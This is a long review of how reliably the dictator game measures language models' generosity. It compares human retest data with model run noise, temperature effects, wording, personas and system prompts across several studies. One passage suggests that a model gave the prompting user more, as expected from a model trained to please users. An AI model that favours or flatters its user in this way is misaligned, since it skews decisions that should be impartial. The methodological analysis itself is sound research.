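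Some decisions are also more stable than others. Frei and colleagues found correlations of 0.43 to 0.57 on the four sliders that measure whether people consider the other person's payoff at all. The correlations were 0.24 to 0.38 on the two sliders that measure only the degree, such as prosocial versus altruistic. They conclude that caring about others at all is a stable tendency and that its exact form depends more on the situation. The lower correlations may also partly reflect the sample, in which almost nobody was competitive or altruistic. If most people answer these two sliders alike, there is little variance to correlate.

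*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* sorts people into three types of social preference and reports that each person's type is stable over time. Estimates of each individual's exact preferences added little or nothing to predictions of behaviour in other games. This suggests that a retest is likely to reproduce the difference between someone who gives nothing and someone who gives half, but may well not reproduce a difference as small as 40 versus 46 percent.

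### Steady averages and changing ranks

A group's average can stay the same even when individuals change how much they give, because some people's increases can offset others' decreases. Among the people who took part in all six waves of the Mechanical Turk panel, the mean angle was 23.5 degrees in the first wave and 22.0 degrees four years later, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 23 percent of them had moved to a different category, for example from prosocial to individualistic.

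The measurement error of a mean is far smaller than that of an individual score. In the statistical model that Frei and colleagues fitted to all waves, one person's angles scatter around that person's own trend with a standard deviation of about 7.2 degrees. If this is taken as the standard error of measurement, the smallest change in an individual's score that can be distinguished from noise is 1.96 × √2 × 7.2, or about 20 degrees. That is most of the 25-degree distance between the two most common scores in the sample, which are near 10 degrees (near-perfect selfishness) and near 35 degrees (near-perfect concern for joint payoffs). For the 397 people in the last wave, the standard error of the mean was only about 0.7 degrees.

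The two kinds of stability differ even more sharply in the Paraguayan data. Chuang and Schechter used four versions of the dictator game, which varied whether the recipient learned who the dictator was and whether the dictator chose the recipient. In both years, people gave least in the anonymous game with a random recipient and most when they had chosen the recipient and would be identified. These averages were 5,080 and 5,930 guaraníes in 2007, and 2,510 and 3,690 in 2009. The other two versions fell in between, in the same order both times. The effect of the rules on giving was therefore repeatable, although the 2009 sample covered only two villages and gave much less overall. But the four correlations between individuals' gifts in 2007 and 2009 ranged from −0.12 to 0.14, and none was distinguishable from zero.

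The well-known human average of 28 percent is not evidence that individual people give consistently. The average could be the same in every new experiment even if each participant's generosity changed from one month to the next.

### People change between tests

Retests at different intervals help separate noise in the test from real change in the person. If few people's orientation changes within a week, the one-week correlation of 0.79 for the Slider Measure in the Mechanical Turk panel falls short of 1 mostly because of noise. Dividing the later correlations by 0.79 gives a rough estimate of how stable the orientation itself is, about 0.81 over two years and 0.73 over four. On this estimate, noise lowers the two-year correlation about as much as real change does.

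Frei and colleagues report no one-week figure for the dictator game, but an argument Chuang and Schechter make about their trust questions also applies to it. If recent experiences caused most of the variation, correlations should fall as more time passes, whereas measurement error should lower them equally at any interval. The correlation for the dictator game was the same after four years as after two, which suggests that measurement error is the larger problem. But people may instead have changed during the first two years and then settled.

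The German students did become less generous between April and July. In one of the games that Brosig and colleagues used, both players started with 500 laboratory cents and the dictator could take any part of the other's money in steps of 50. The possible splits were the same as in an ordinary dictator game over 1,000 cents in which the dictator can give at most half. In three other versions, each cent taken was worth two cents, one and a half cents or half a cent to the dictator. In April, 19 percent of the students took everything in all four versions. The figure rose to 52 percent in June and 86 percent in July. Only seven students made the same decisions in all three waves, and all seven took everything every time.

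The students met new recipients each time and got no feedback on anyone else's decisions, so they were not retaliating for earlier treatment. In July the researchers changed the procedure by describing all the games at the start of the session, but much of the shift had already happened by June. They suspect that some of the generosity in laboratory experiments disappears once people become familiar with the situation. Sass and Weimann (2011) saw a similar decline over repeated waves of a public-good game, in which players pay into a common pot. Most of the decline came from people who at first contributed if others did and later contributed nothing.

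The decline was only slight among Frei and colleagues' participants, who became more selfish by about half a degree per year. But people's experience in one test can affect how they behave in the next. One Paraguayan villager sent all his money to a partner in a trust game in 2002, and the partner kept everything. When the researchers came back in 2007, he told one of them that he remembered and had learned his lesson. Older people in the Mechanical Turk panel also changed less between waves than younger ones.

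### A benchmark for the test

A fixed model in a fresh session has no memory of the first test and hasn't changed since, so its scores should repeat better than people's do. A retest correlation above 0.45 therefore doesn't show that a model has a more stable character than a person. Human retests a week apart are a closer comparison than those four years apart because people have less time to change, though they may still remember their earlier answers.

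Models' answers cluster at the equal split, which lowers the test-retest correlation even when those answers are no noisier than people's. A correlation below 0.45 therefore does not mean that models are erratic.

The human figures are more useful for judging the dictator game itself. A single decision ranks people poorly, even when they play for real money, and six related decisions rank them better. This supports averaging over several versions of the game when ranking models, although the slider results suggest the gain may be smaller than the formula predicts.

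The coefficient of 0.45 is based on one decision per person, so the equivalent for a model is a single run, not the mean of 100 runs.

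## Repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt

Language models often give the same amount in repeated runs. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 50 valid answers from each of 17 chatbots in each of six games, which Mei and colleagues had used earlier that year to compare ChatGPT with people. Most of the chatbots they discuss in detail gave 50 dollars in the dictator game, an even split, and their answers varied much less than people's did. In the Llama 3 and Claude 3 families, the smaller models varied more than the larger ones.

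A model can choose consistently in one game but not in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every run of the prisoner's dilemma. In a risk game where players decide how many boxes to open and one box holds a bomb, it opened fewer than 50 boxes in 44 percent of runs and more than 50 in 46 percent.

Brookins and DeBacker (2024) reported that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half, and took this as a sign of fairness. Dodivers and Rafai (2025) replicated the experiment in *Uncovering the fairness of AI* to explore other explanations, such as half being an obvious answer.

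### Ten models, 150 runs per prompt

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports dictator-game decisions collected from ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. The models divided five sums, from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, and each prompt told the model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. The researchers sent every prompt 150 times at the model's default temperature, which produced 1,500 decisions per model.

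Their table combines the two wealth prompts and gives a mean and a standard error for each sum. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of answers gives the standard deviation of single answers. For 20 rupees, the results are:

| Model | Mean giving share | Standard deviation of single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0 points |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 5 points |
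| GPT-4o | 48% | 7 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 14 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 17 points |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25% | 23 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 16 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5% | 2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1% | 0.5 points |

Two of these model names are uncertain because the paper refers to GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but its list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

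The models at the two ends of the table varied least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 answers, and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Opus mostly gave about one rupee out of 20, or 5 percent. The models in between varied more. A model that gave nothing in half of its runs and an even split in the other half would have a mean of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 25 points. Kimi K1.5's figures are close to these, so probably few of its answers were near its mean of 25 percent.

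These standard deviations are upper limits on run-to-run noise, because they also include any effect of the sentence about wealth. For example, Sonnet 4.5 gave half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees every time, and 20 percent of 2,000 rupees every time. For 20,000 rupees, its mean was 35 percent and its standard deviation was about 15 points, which is what an even mix of 20 and 50 percent would produce. Most likely, the model always gave 20 percent under one wealth prompt and 50 percent under the other, with no run-to-run noise.

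Noise also depends on the sum. GPT-5.1's standard deviation was 12 points for 200,000 rupees and 24 points for 20,000. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's noise will be the same on different prompts.

Studies can also disagree because they handle unusable answers differently. Polachek and colleagues told the models to reply with only a number and excluded replies that strayed too far from that format. This removed 244 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,500 dictator game answers, including 119 of the 300 for 2,000 rupees. If the excluded replies were more or less generous on average than the rest, a laboratory that extracted numbers from them would report a different score for the same model.

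### Temperature and reasoning

Identical answers in a sample don't prove that a model would never give a different one. A model that chose another amount in 2 percent of runs would still produce 150 identical answers in a row about 5 percent of the time. So even Sonnet 4.5's 150 identical answers per prompt only suggest that it would choose another amount in less than about 2 percent of runs. With 50 identical answers, as in the study by Xie and colleagues, that upper limit is about 6 percent.

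Temperature changes how often these rare answers appear. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives half with probability 0.98 and nothing with probability 0.02. At 0.5 it would give nothing about once in 2,400 runs, and at 2 about once in eight. Its average giving share would be almost exactly 50 percent at 0.5 and about 44 percent at 2. A low temperature therefore makes scores steadier partly by removing the minority answers, which are also part of the model's behaviour.

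Some models' average results barely vary between batches of runs, even at ordinary temperatures. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open models through several economic games at a temperature of 0.7, repeating the ultimatum game in batches of 50. For five models, the standard deviation of the average offer across batches was 0.00. Individual offers may have varied more, because averaging 50 of them removes much of the noise.

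Reasoning adds another source of variation because the model first samples a long text, and its answer then depends on that text. By the end of each text, one answer may have nearly all the probability, but that answer can differ between runs. Zhang and colleagues calculated Llama's average giving from the token probabilities of a single answer, but for a model that reasons first, researchers have to sample many complete runs.

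Reasoning does not always make a model's giving more variable. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, but in the dictator game for 20 rupees its answers had a standard deviation of only half a point, compared with about 7 points in the ultimatum game for the same sum. In the two ultimatum-game reasoning texts that Polachek and colleagues print, the model considers several offers, from 1 rupee up to 8 or 10, and settles on 5, although its most common offer overall was 1 rupee. In that game it has to consider whether its offer will be rejected, whereas a dictator who wants the most money keeps everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, was much less consistent as dictator, with standard deviations of 10 to 19 points.

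Bin Tareaf's results for other games are mixed too. In the prisoner's dilemma, R1-Distill, the only model in his sample that its developer had trained to reason, varied the most of any model. The standard deviation of its cooperation rate between ten-round games was 30 points, compared with 0 to 19 points for the other models, but this is one model and only 11 games. He also told the other models to reason step by step, which changed one model's average cooperation rate by 99 points, but that is separate from how much the rate varied between games.

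### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

Even at temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable token, the probabilities it calculates can differ slightly from one run to the next. This happens because computers round after each step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

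A language model performs billions of additions to calculate the probabilities for its next token. Providers usually process requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many requests arrive at that moment. A different batch size may change the order in which the hardware adds the numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. The same prompt can then produce slightly different probabilities at different times, even though the model hasn't changed.

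These differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Rounding will not change the answer if a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "50" and 0.05 to "0", but it may decide whether the model gives half or nothing if the probabilities are 0.4801 and 0.4800. An answer in the dictator game is only a token or two long, so near-ties should be rare. When the model reasons first, it may produce thousands of tokens, so near-ties have many more chances to occur. One changed word early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument and then to a different amount.

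Yagubyan found that 7.9 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts were inconsistent at temperature 0, but this is an upper limit on this effect because he also shuffled the answers the model was judging. Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can largely avoid the problem by keeping the batch size fixed.

### How many runs a score needs

In a give-or-keep game with a true giving rate of 0.6, 24 independent runs produce a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.4 to 0.8. A model that scores 0.6 in 24 runs may therefore have a true giving rate below 0.5 or close to 0.8. Halving the standard error requires four times as many runs. With 400 runs, it falls to about 0.025 and the interval narrows to 0.55 to 0.65.

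The usual formula for the standard error fails when every run produces the same answer. If a model gives every time in 24 runs, the calculated standard error is zero, but a model with a true giving rate of 0.88 would produce such a streak almost 5 percent of the time. Language models often produce identical answers across runs, so researchers should use an interval that works when the observed rate is 0 or 1, such as the exact binomial interval.

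Comparing two batches takes more runs than estimating one score. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs roughly

runs per batch = 16 × variance of single answers / difference²

For a giving rate near 0.6, the variance is 0.24, so detecting a change of ten percentage points takes about 380 runs before the change and 380 after it. For a giving share, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the model. Detecting a difference of five points takes about 16 runs per batch with GPT-4's standard deviation of 5 points, but about 340 with Kimi's 23. Using the same number of runs for every model wastes calls on the consistent models and leaves the variable ones poorly measured. For example, the ten runs per wording that Einwiller and colleagues used would leave a standard error of nearly 4 points for a model with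 a standard deviation of 12.

When a model exposes its token probabilities and answers without reasoning, researchers can calculate its score from those probabilities and avoid most of the repeated runs. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this method on a questionnaire about how models behave. For the seven of 25 models that exposed their probabilities, the calculated scores and the averages over 30 runs correlated at 0.999 on average.

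### Run noise compared with differences between models

Polachek and colleagues report means and standard errors but no intraclass correlation (ICC). Their table is enough to estimate one. The variance between models comes from the ten means, and the error variance is the average of the ten models' variances. The table below gives the results for each sum, with the estimated reliability of a single run in the last column.

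| Sum in rupees | Standard deviation between models | Typical standard deviation between runs | Single-run ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points | 11 points | 0.77 |
| 200 | 18 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 16 points | 14 points | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 20 points | 13 points | 0.69 |
| 200,000 | 21 points | 13 points | 0.74 |

On these figures, one answer from each model ranks the ten models moderately well. Averaging 100 runs per model would give an ICC above 0.99 for every sum. The single-run values are also higher than the test-retest correlation of 0.45 for a single dictator decision by people, who were retested at least two years later.

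However, the prompt probably accounts for much of the difference between models. Polachek and colleagues adapted it from a human experiment designed to elicit low offers. They told the model to respond as if it were human and pointed out that it would keep the most money by giving the receiver as little as possible. Some models gave almost nothing, while others gave half. The ICC may therefore reflect how strongly each model responds to this hint at least as much as how generous it is. GPT-3.5 Turbo, known for giving half under a standard prompt, gave only 6 to 21 percent under this one.

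Models may differ much less under a more neutral prompt. According to the Russian news portal Rambler, researchers at the Perm campus of HSE University tested ten models from the United States, China and Russia and published the results in the *Journal of the New Economic Association*. People gave about 28 to 30 percent of the sum on average, and the models gave 41 to 68 percent more than that, or roughly 40 to 50 percent of the sum. If this range covers all ten models, the standard deviation between them is only about 3 percentage points.

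The news report gives no figure for run noise, but with such a narrow range, a standard deviation of 5 points between runs would give a single-run ICC of 9 / (9 + 25), or 0.26. A standard deviation of 12 points would give 0.06. This much run noise hardly matters in the table above, but here it would make a ranking from single runs nearly useless.

Another study from Perm shows that model rankings can change between studies. In *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026) gave five models 20 participant profiles, male and female, and collected 1,000 decisions about dividing 10 dollars. Grok-4 and YandexGPT 5 Pro were the most generous, and Gigachat 2 Max and a Qwen3 model were the least. In the ten-model study, which Parshakov also led, Qwen was among the most generous and Grok was among the closest to people. Sampling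 error is unlikely to be the main reason for the change, since each model made 200 decisions if they were split evenly. The profiles, the prompts and possibly the model versions differed between the studies, and any of these could have changed the order.

Trivial differences between models can also produce a high coefficient. If two models always gave 50 percent and another always gave 49, there would be no run noise and the ICC would be 1. Bin Tareaf encountered this problem with I², a related statistic that estimates the share of variation between averages that is not due to sampling error. It reached 100 percent on four of his five main outcomes. He considered it uninformative because the models' answers varied so little between repetitions that any difference in their averages would raise I² to its maximum. He recommends instead reporting the standard deviation between models in the units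 of the game.

His twelve models did differ in the ultimatum game, where average offers ranged from 20 to 60 percent. His published means and standard deviations give an ICC of about 0.97 for a batch of 50 offers. But consistent answers did not make the models resemble people. In the dictator game, none of the twelve passed his test of whether a model's average giving was equivalent to the human average of 28 percent, with a margin of five points either way.

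Contreras's questionnaire produced similarly high figures. He gave 25 models 300 questions about their own behaviour, such as how often they refuse requests or add disclaimers, and asked each question 30 times in fresh conversations at a temperature of 1. The correlations across runs were at least 0.965. Two averages of 15 runs each would correlate at 0.965 even if the reliability of a single run were only about 0.65. The correlations also aren't comparable to those from a human retest, because conditions stayed constant between runs.

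Contreras also found that this consistency did not extend across question formats. Some questions asked the models to rate a statement about themselves, and others asked them to choose what they would do in a described situation. The two formats covered the same tendencies but produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07. The models' self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human judgments of how the models behaved.

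## Small changes of wording, framing and system prompt

Sending one prompt 150 times shows how steady the answers to that prompt are, but not how the model would have answered a differently worded prompt. Testing that requires a measure of parallel-forms reliability, the degree to which differently worded versions of a test give the same scores. Psychologists call two forms parallel when every subject has the same true score T on both and the forms have the same error variance.

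The correlation between the two forms across subjects then equals the reliability, as it does for a retest. The hardest requirement to meet is that the true score T stays the same. If only one form describes the recipient as a friend, a subject has a reason to give more on that form, so a gap between the two scores is not evidence that the test is unreliable.

### Which changes count as a rewording

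Researchers have altered dictator prompts in many ways, and they often call all the resulting differences "prompt sensitivity". The changes fall into three groups:

- Equivalent rewordings leave the decision as it was. The same player divides the same sum with the same recipient, has the same options and receives the same advice, if any, on how to choose. Replacing "divide" with "allocate" is an example.
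- Task changes alter the sum, the unit, the recipient or the options.
- Character instructions tell the model who to be, how to feel or what to value.

Only equivalent rewordings test parallel-forms reliability. A model that gives more to a friend than to a stranger is responding to a real difference, and a test that gave the same score in both cases might be insensitive to that difference.

Researchers need to decide which wordings count as equivalent before they see the scores. If they drop every wording that changes the result on the grounds that it can't have been equivalent, the remaining wordings will agree by construction. One independent check is to give both wordings to people and see whether they answer alike. Jung and colleagues collected human answers to their reworded questionnaire items, which makes such a comparison possible.

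### Ten wordings and eight models

Einwiller and colleagues came closest to a parallel-forms test of the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction by hand because they doubted that a language model's paraphrases would stay neutral. Their example, with the blanks filled in, reads "Assume, you have 10$. Decide how to distribute them between you and a participant."

Eight models received each version ten times at a temperature of 1: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The study then repeated the whole set with eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, changing one at a time and keeping the other two at their defaults. This produced up to 100 answers per model for each variant.

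DeepSeek and Claude 3 Haiku stayed very close to an equal split throughout. The share Gemini 2.0 Flash kept varied greatly with small changes in wording. Grok 3 mini was also erratic, and Mixtral was too, to a lesser extent. When models left the equal split, they usually gave away more than half, except Qwen, which kept more for itself more often than the others did.

Einwiller and colleagues plot the distributions of these results but report no reliability coefficient. Each plot also pools the ten wordings, so it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from wording. Suppose one model gives 30 or 70 percent at random under every wording, while another always gives 30 percent under five of the wordings and 70 percent under the other five. Their plots would look identical, although wording has no effect on the first model and completely determines the second model's answers.

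Because the design has ten runs per wording, a researcher can separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. The variance due to wording is the variance of a model's ten wording averages minus one tenth of its run-to-run variance. For example, if the wording averages had a standard deviation of 9 points and single runs had one of 12, the variance due to wording would be about 81 − 14.4 = 66.6, or a standard deviation of about 8 points.

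The scoring adds another source of error. The models answered in free text, and each model then converted its own answer into a record of how much it had kept and how much it had given. If a model confuses the two players at this step, a gift of 3 dollars is recorded as a gift of 7, while an equal split is still recorded correctly. Some of the apparent stability of DeepSeek and Claude 3 Haiku, and some of the apparent instability of other models, could therefore come from the scoring. Einwiller and colleagues considered using a panel of judges but decided against it for simplicity. They also excluded refusals and records with invalid values.

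### Amounts and units

Changing the amounts or units changes the task, not just its wording. Einwiller and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that such variants are not exactly equivalent. Gemini 2.0 Flash, unlike people, became much more generous with larger amounts. This is an unusual response to a real change in the task, but it is not by itself a sign of unreliability, because a model could show the same upward trend every time.

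Two of the units, "Bitcoin" and "BTC", provide a better test of rewording because they name the same currency. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Replacing dollars with bitcoins changes the stakes, since ten bitcoins are worth vastly more than ten dollars, but replacing "Bitcoin" with "BTC" changes only the wording. However, this is a single comparison for a single model.

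The ten-model study by Polachek and colleagues has the widest range of stakes. They took all but the largest of their sums from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and others in villages in Northeast India, where 20,000 rupees was equivalent to about 1,600 hours of local wages. In that experiment, an ultimatum game, proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Among the models playing the same game, only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered the share it offered with each larger sum.

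In the dictator game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently gives away half at some sums and a fifth at 2,000 rupees, with no obvious relation to the stakes. Testing it only at 2,000 rupees would make it look fairly selfish, while testing it only at 20 would make it look egalitarian. Either result would be correct for the sum tested, but it would be misleading to quote it as the model's altruism without naming that sum.

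The sentence about the player's existing wealth also affected offers in the ultimatum game. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less when it had wealth, though the effect was very small for Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Andersen's participants showed no significant effect of wealth. Changing this sentence changes the task as well as the wording, but many experimenters would treat it as background and copy it from one prompt to the next without thinking.

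### Recipients and the option to take

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, varied the recipient directly. He ran 10,000 dictator-game trials with each of ten models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Phi-3 and GPT-4o families. For each trial he randomly drew a sum between 10 and 100 dollars, a persona, a temperature and a relationship. The players were friends, strangers who would never interact again, or strangers who would meet after the game. In half of the designs the dictator could only give money, and in the others they could also take it from the recipient.

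Eight of the ten models gave significantly more to a stranger they would meet afterwards than to one they would not, six gave more to a friend, and seven gave less when they could also take. These effects all run in the same direction as in people. When the size of the sum changed, five models responded as people do, three responded in the opposite way, and two showed no significant response.

These are regularities in how models respond to the task, and a disposition can include them. A person who gives 10 dollars to strangers and 50 to friends is not behaving inconsistently. The same holds for a model, provided it shows the same difference when someone repeats the experiment.

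However, Ma's figures include only trials in which the model correctly calculated what both players would end up with. These made up 96 percent of trials for Llama 3.1 70B, 54 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 5 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. The result of giving nothing is easier to calculate than the result of giving 37 dollars, so the included trials may over-represent simple gifts, especially for the weaker models.

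### First person, third person and adviser

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper in a Federal Reserve Board series, compared three ways of presenting the game to ten open-weight models. In the first-person version, the user and the model divide a pot between them, and the model chooses what share to offer. In the third-person version, Player A and Player B divide the pot, and the model is Player A. In the adviser version, the model helps Player A choose.

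They fitted a regression for each model with 120 answers. The table below gives the estimated offers as percentages of the pot, for prompts that did not ask for a rationale. It leaves out the effect of the pot's size, which was small.

| Model | Adviser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 |
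| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adviser column differs from the others because Cook and colleagues told the adviser that Player A wants as many points as possible. Recommending that Player A give nothing is then good advice, and it reveals little about the model's own generosity.

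Switching the prompt from first to third person changes the recipient as well as the wording. In the first-person version the money goes to the user who wrote the prompt, and in the third-person version it goes to an anonymous Player B. Maverick gave the user 18 percentage points more than it gave Player B, as one might expect from a model trained to please its users. The two Mistral Small models gave the user 28 and 22 points less than they gave Player B.

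These changes barely show in the average over all ten models, which is about 33 percent in the first person and 38 percent in the third. The ranking of the models is less stable than the average. The first-person and third-person estimates correlate at about 0.74 across the ten models, but mostly because Gemma 3 and Maverick gave almost nothing to Player B in either version. Among the other eight models the correlation is only about 0.27. That figure is a rough indication of how much a change of perspective can alter the ranking, because eight models from four developers are a small sample and the two versions aren't strictly parallel.

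Cook and colleagues' pie game serves as a control for these shifts. One player divides the pot and the other picks which part to take. A fair divider and a selfish one would both split it equally, because the selfish one would otherwise be left with the smaller part. The eight models they tested offered close to half, and the change of perspective moved their offers by at most about four points. Perspective therefore has large effects when the divider could gain by keeping more, but not in every decision about dividing money.

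Some models may also have misread the game. Cook and colleagues let the recipient reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Because rejection can't hurt the dictator, this is still a dictator game, although it sounds like an ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified offering 40 percent by noting that people commonly accept such offers, and Gemma 3 described its near-zero offers as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing, but neither reason fits the rules. Written rationales are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but if Phi 4 did mistake the game for an ultimatum game, its 40 percent offer would not measure altruism.

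### The same payoffs in a different story

Cook and colleagues then wrote masked versions that kept the game's payoffs but presented the choice as a story. In one, the user has come back from Japan with yen and can exchange them at full value or sell them to a friend at a discount. In another, a landlord can lower the rent of a tenant who already pays the market rate. In a third, a currency trader can offer a discount to an institutional buyer. In each story the discount is a pure gift, so the decision-maker earns most by offering none.

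Offers generally moved toward zero. OLMo 2, which advised giving 53 percent in the plain game, offered 22 percent in one rent version and 6 percent in the other. Phi 4 fell from 52 percent to 16 and 6. The two Llama 4 models dropped to zero in the currency versions. The disguised versions did not lower every offer, though. Phi 4 offered 53 percent when the user was selling yen, and Gemma 3, which gave nothing in the plain game, offered 12 to 13 percent in the rent versions.

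Whether a mask is equivalent depends on what is supposed to stay constant. Economists often describe altruism as a preference over how much money each player gets. Cook and colleagues used such a model, adapted from Fehr and Schmidt, in which the value of offering a proportion p is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is what the dictator keeps. The weight α measures the dislike of having more than the other player, and β the dislike of having less. The formula has no term for pots, yen or rent, so a model with fixed weights should make the same offer in every version. Under this formula the masks are parallel forms of the same test, but several models' offers differ widely between them.

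Most people would not accept that definition. A person can split a windfall with a stranger and still refuse to give a bank a discount, because businesses do not normally expect gifts from one another. Cook and colleagues chose masks that imply increasing social distance, which also lowers giving in people. One rent version calls for a prediction of the reduction the landlord will offer, so it collects forecasts rather than choices. These masks change the recipient and the meaning of the transfer, so they belong with the task changes. Cook and colleagues did not test the masked versions on people, so nobody knows how much of the drop would also occur with human dictators.

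The same experiment also tested a smaller change, closer to an equivalent rewording, by asking for a rationale along with the number in half of the prompts. In the plain dictator game, this request changed offers by at most about six points in any model. In the yen version, it lowered OLMo 2's offer by 21 points, from about 39 to 17 percent. The decision is the same with or without a rationale, but a model that writes its reasons first may arrive at a different answer, so researchers who treat the request as a matter of formatting will have trouble reproducing each other's scores.

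### Instructions that assign a character

Telling a model to be selfish changes the task, so the drop in Llama's giving under Zhang and colleagues' "selfish" prompt shows that the model followed the instruction. A model that gave the same amount under either prompt would have higher parallel-forms reliability but would be worse at adopting an assigned role.

Ma used less direct personas, each combining nine demographic details, such as age, education and occupation, with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Llama 3.1 405B responded to education, sex, marital status and all four personality dimensions, while GPT-4o showed no significant response to any demographic or personality trait he examined. Introverted personas made Llama 3.1 70B more generous but made Llama 3.1 405B less generous.

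Ma mostly reports the direction and statistical significance of these effects, and with thousands of trials per model, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Cook and colleagues give a better idea of the effects' size. They assigned 60 detailed personas to seven models and collected about 25,000 answers from each. Differences between personas explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but only 1 to 6 percent in the other six models. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the plain game but became more generous with almost any persona.

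Cook and colleagues also varied where the persona appeared. Moving the same description between the system prompt and the user's message changed the average offer by 18.5 points for Gemma 3 and by 3 points or less for the other models. Because the description stays the same, researchers can treat the two placements as parallel forms and test reliability within a role. Gemma 3 would do poorly on such a test. Its score in the plain game would not have revealed this, because that score was zero in every version.

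*Sparks of Rationality* induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, either by describing an emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activations. Inducing sadness reliably increased giving in the dictator game, which matches findings in people. This matters for reliability tests because a sad anecdote before the game can raise a score that the experimenter takes to be the model's baseline.

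The same researchers treated wording as noise elsewhere in their work. To measure how models choose between a sure sum and a gamble, they varied both the prompt templates and the payoffs, then fitted one curve to the frequency of risky choices. They also compared several framings of a test in which the model names buying and selling prices for an object. The selling price was below the buying price overall, the reverse of the usual human pattern. A result that holds across several framings is better evidence about the model than one from a single prompt, but these tests were about risk and ownership, and the finding doesn't carry over to giving.

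In a second version of the ultimatum game, Polachek and colleagues repeated their opening instruction, to respond as if human, just before asking for a number. The repetition added no information, but seven of the ten models offered more. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Because most models already offered more than people do, Polachek and colleagues attribute the effect to the wording and not to any insight into human behaviour. They did not test the repetition in the dictator game. The case is borderline because an instruction to respond as if human assigns a character, but repeating it assigns no new one, so the comparison is best classed as an equivalent rewording.

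### The provider's own system prompt

The system prompts that companies write for their chatbots are the hardest to sort. Einwiller and colleagues took four long ones, for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini, from a public collection and removed variables such as the current date. They also used an empty prompt and three very short ones.

Switching between the short prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are an assistant", made little difference except for Mixtral. The long DeepSeek prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama markedly more generous. Grok's prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama, while Claude's had no significant effect on any model. The result for Llama is uncertain because Einwiller and colleagues also list it among the models whose splits hardly changed with the system prompt.

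None of these prompts was written for an economic game. A provider would probably not describe its default prompt as a character, but the word "helpful" suggests one, and a long prompt can contain many such hints. An empty prompt isn't obviously more natural, since most people use chatbots with the provider's instructions in place.

Whether the system prompt counts as part of the subject depends on what the score is meant to describe. If a researcher wants to know how generous the DeepSeek chatbot is, its system prompt is part of the subject, and removing it would mean testing something else. If the researcher is studying an underlying model such as Llama, the prompt is an outside influence, and adding it is an experimental intervention. In both cases, it would be a mistake to average results from an empty prompt and a 1,000-word one as if they were two wordings of the same question. The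 sensible course is to hold the system prompt fixed, publish it with the score, and vary the wording of the game.

Differences in system prompts also limit comparisons between studies. DeepSeek's model stayed near an equal split under the default "helpful assistant" prompt and became more generous under the company's own prompt. Two laboratories could get different scores from the same model on the same day, without either making an error, if one used the API and the other used the chat website.

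### Measurement error or no disposition

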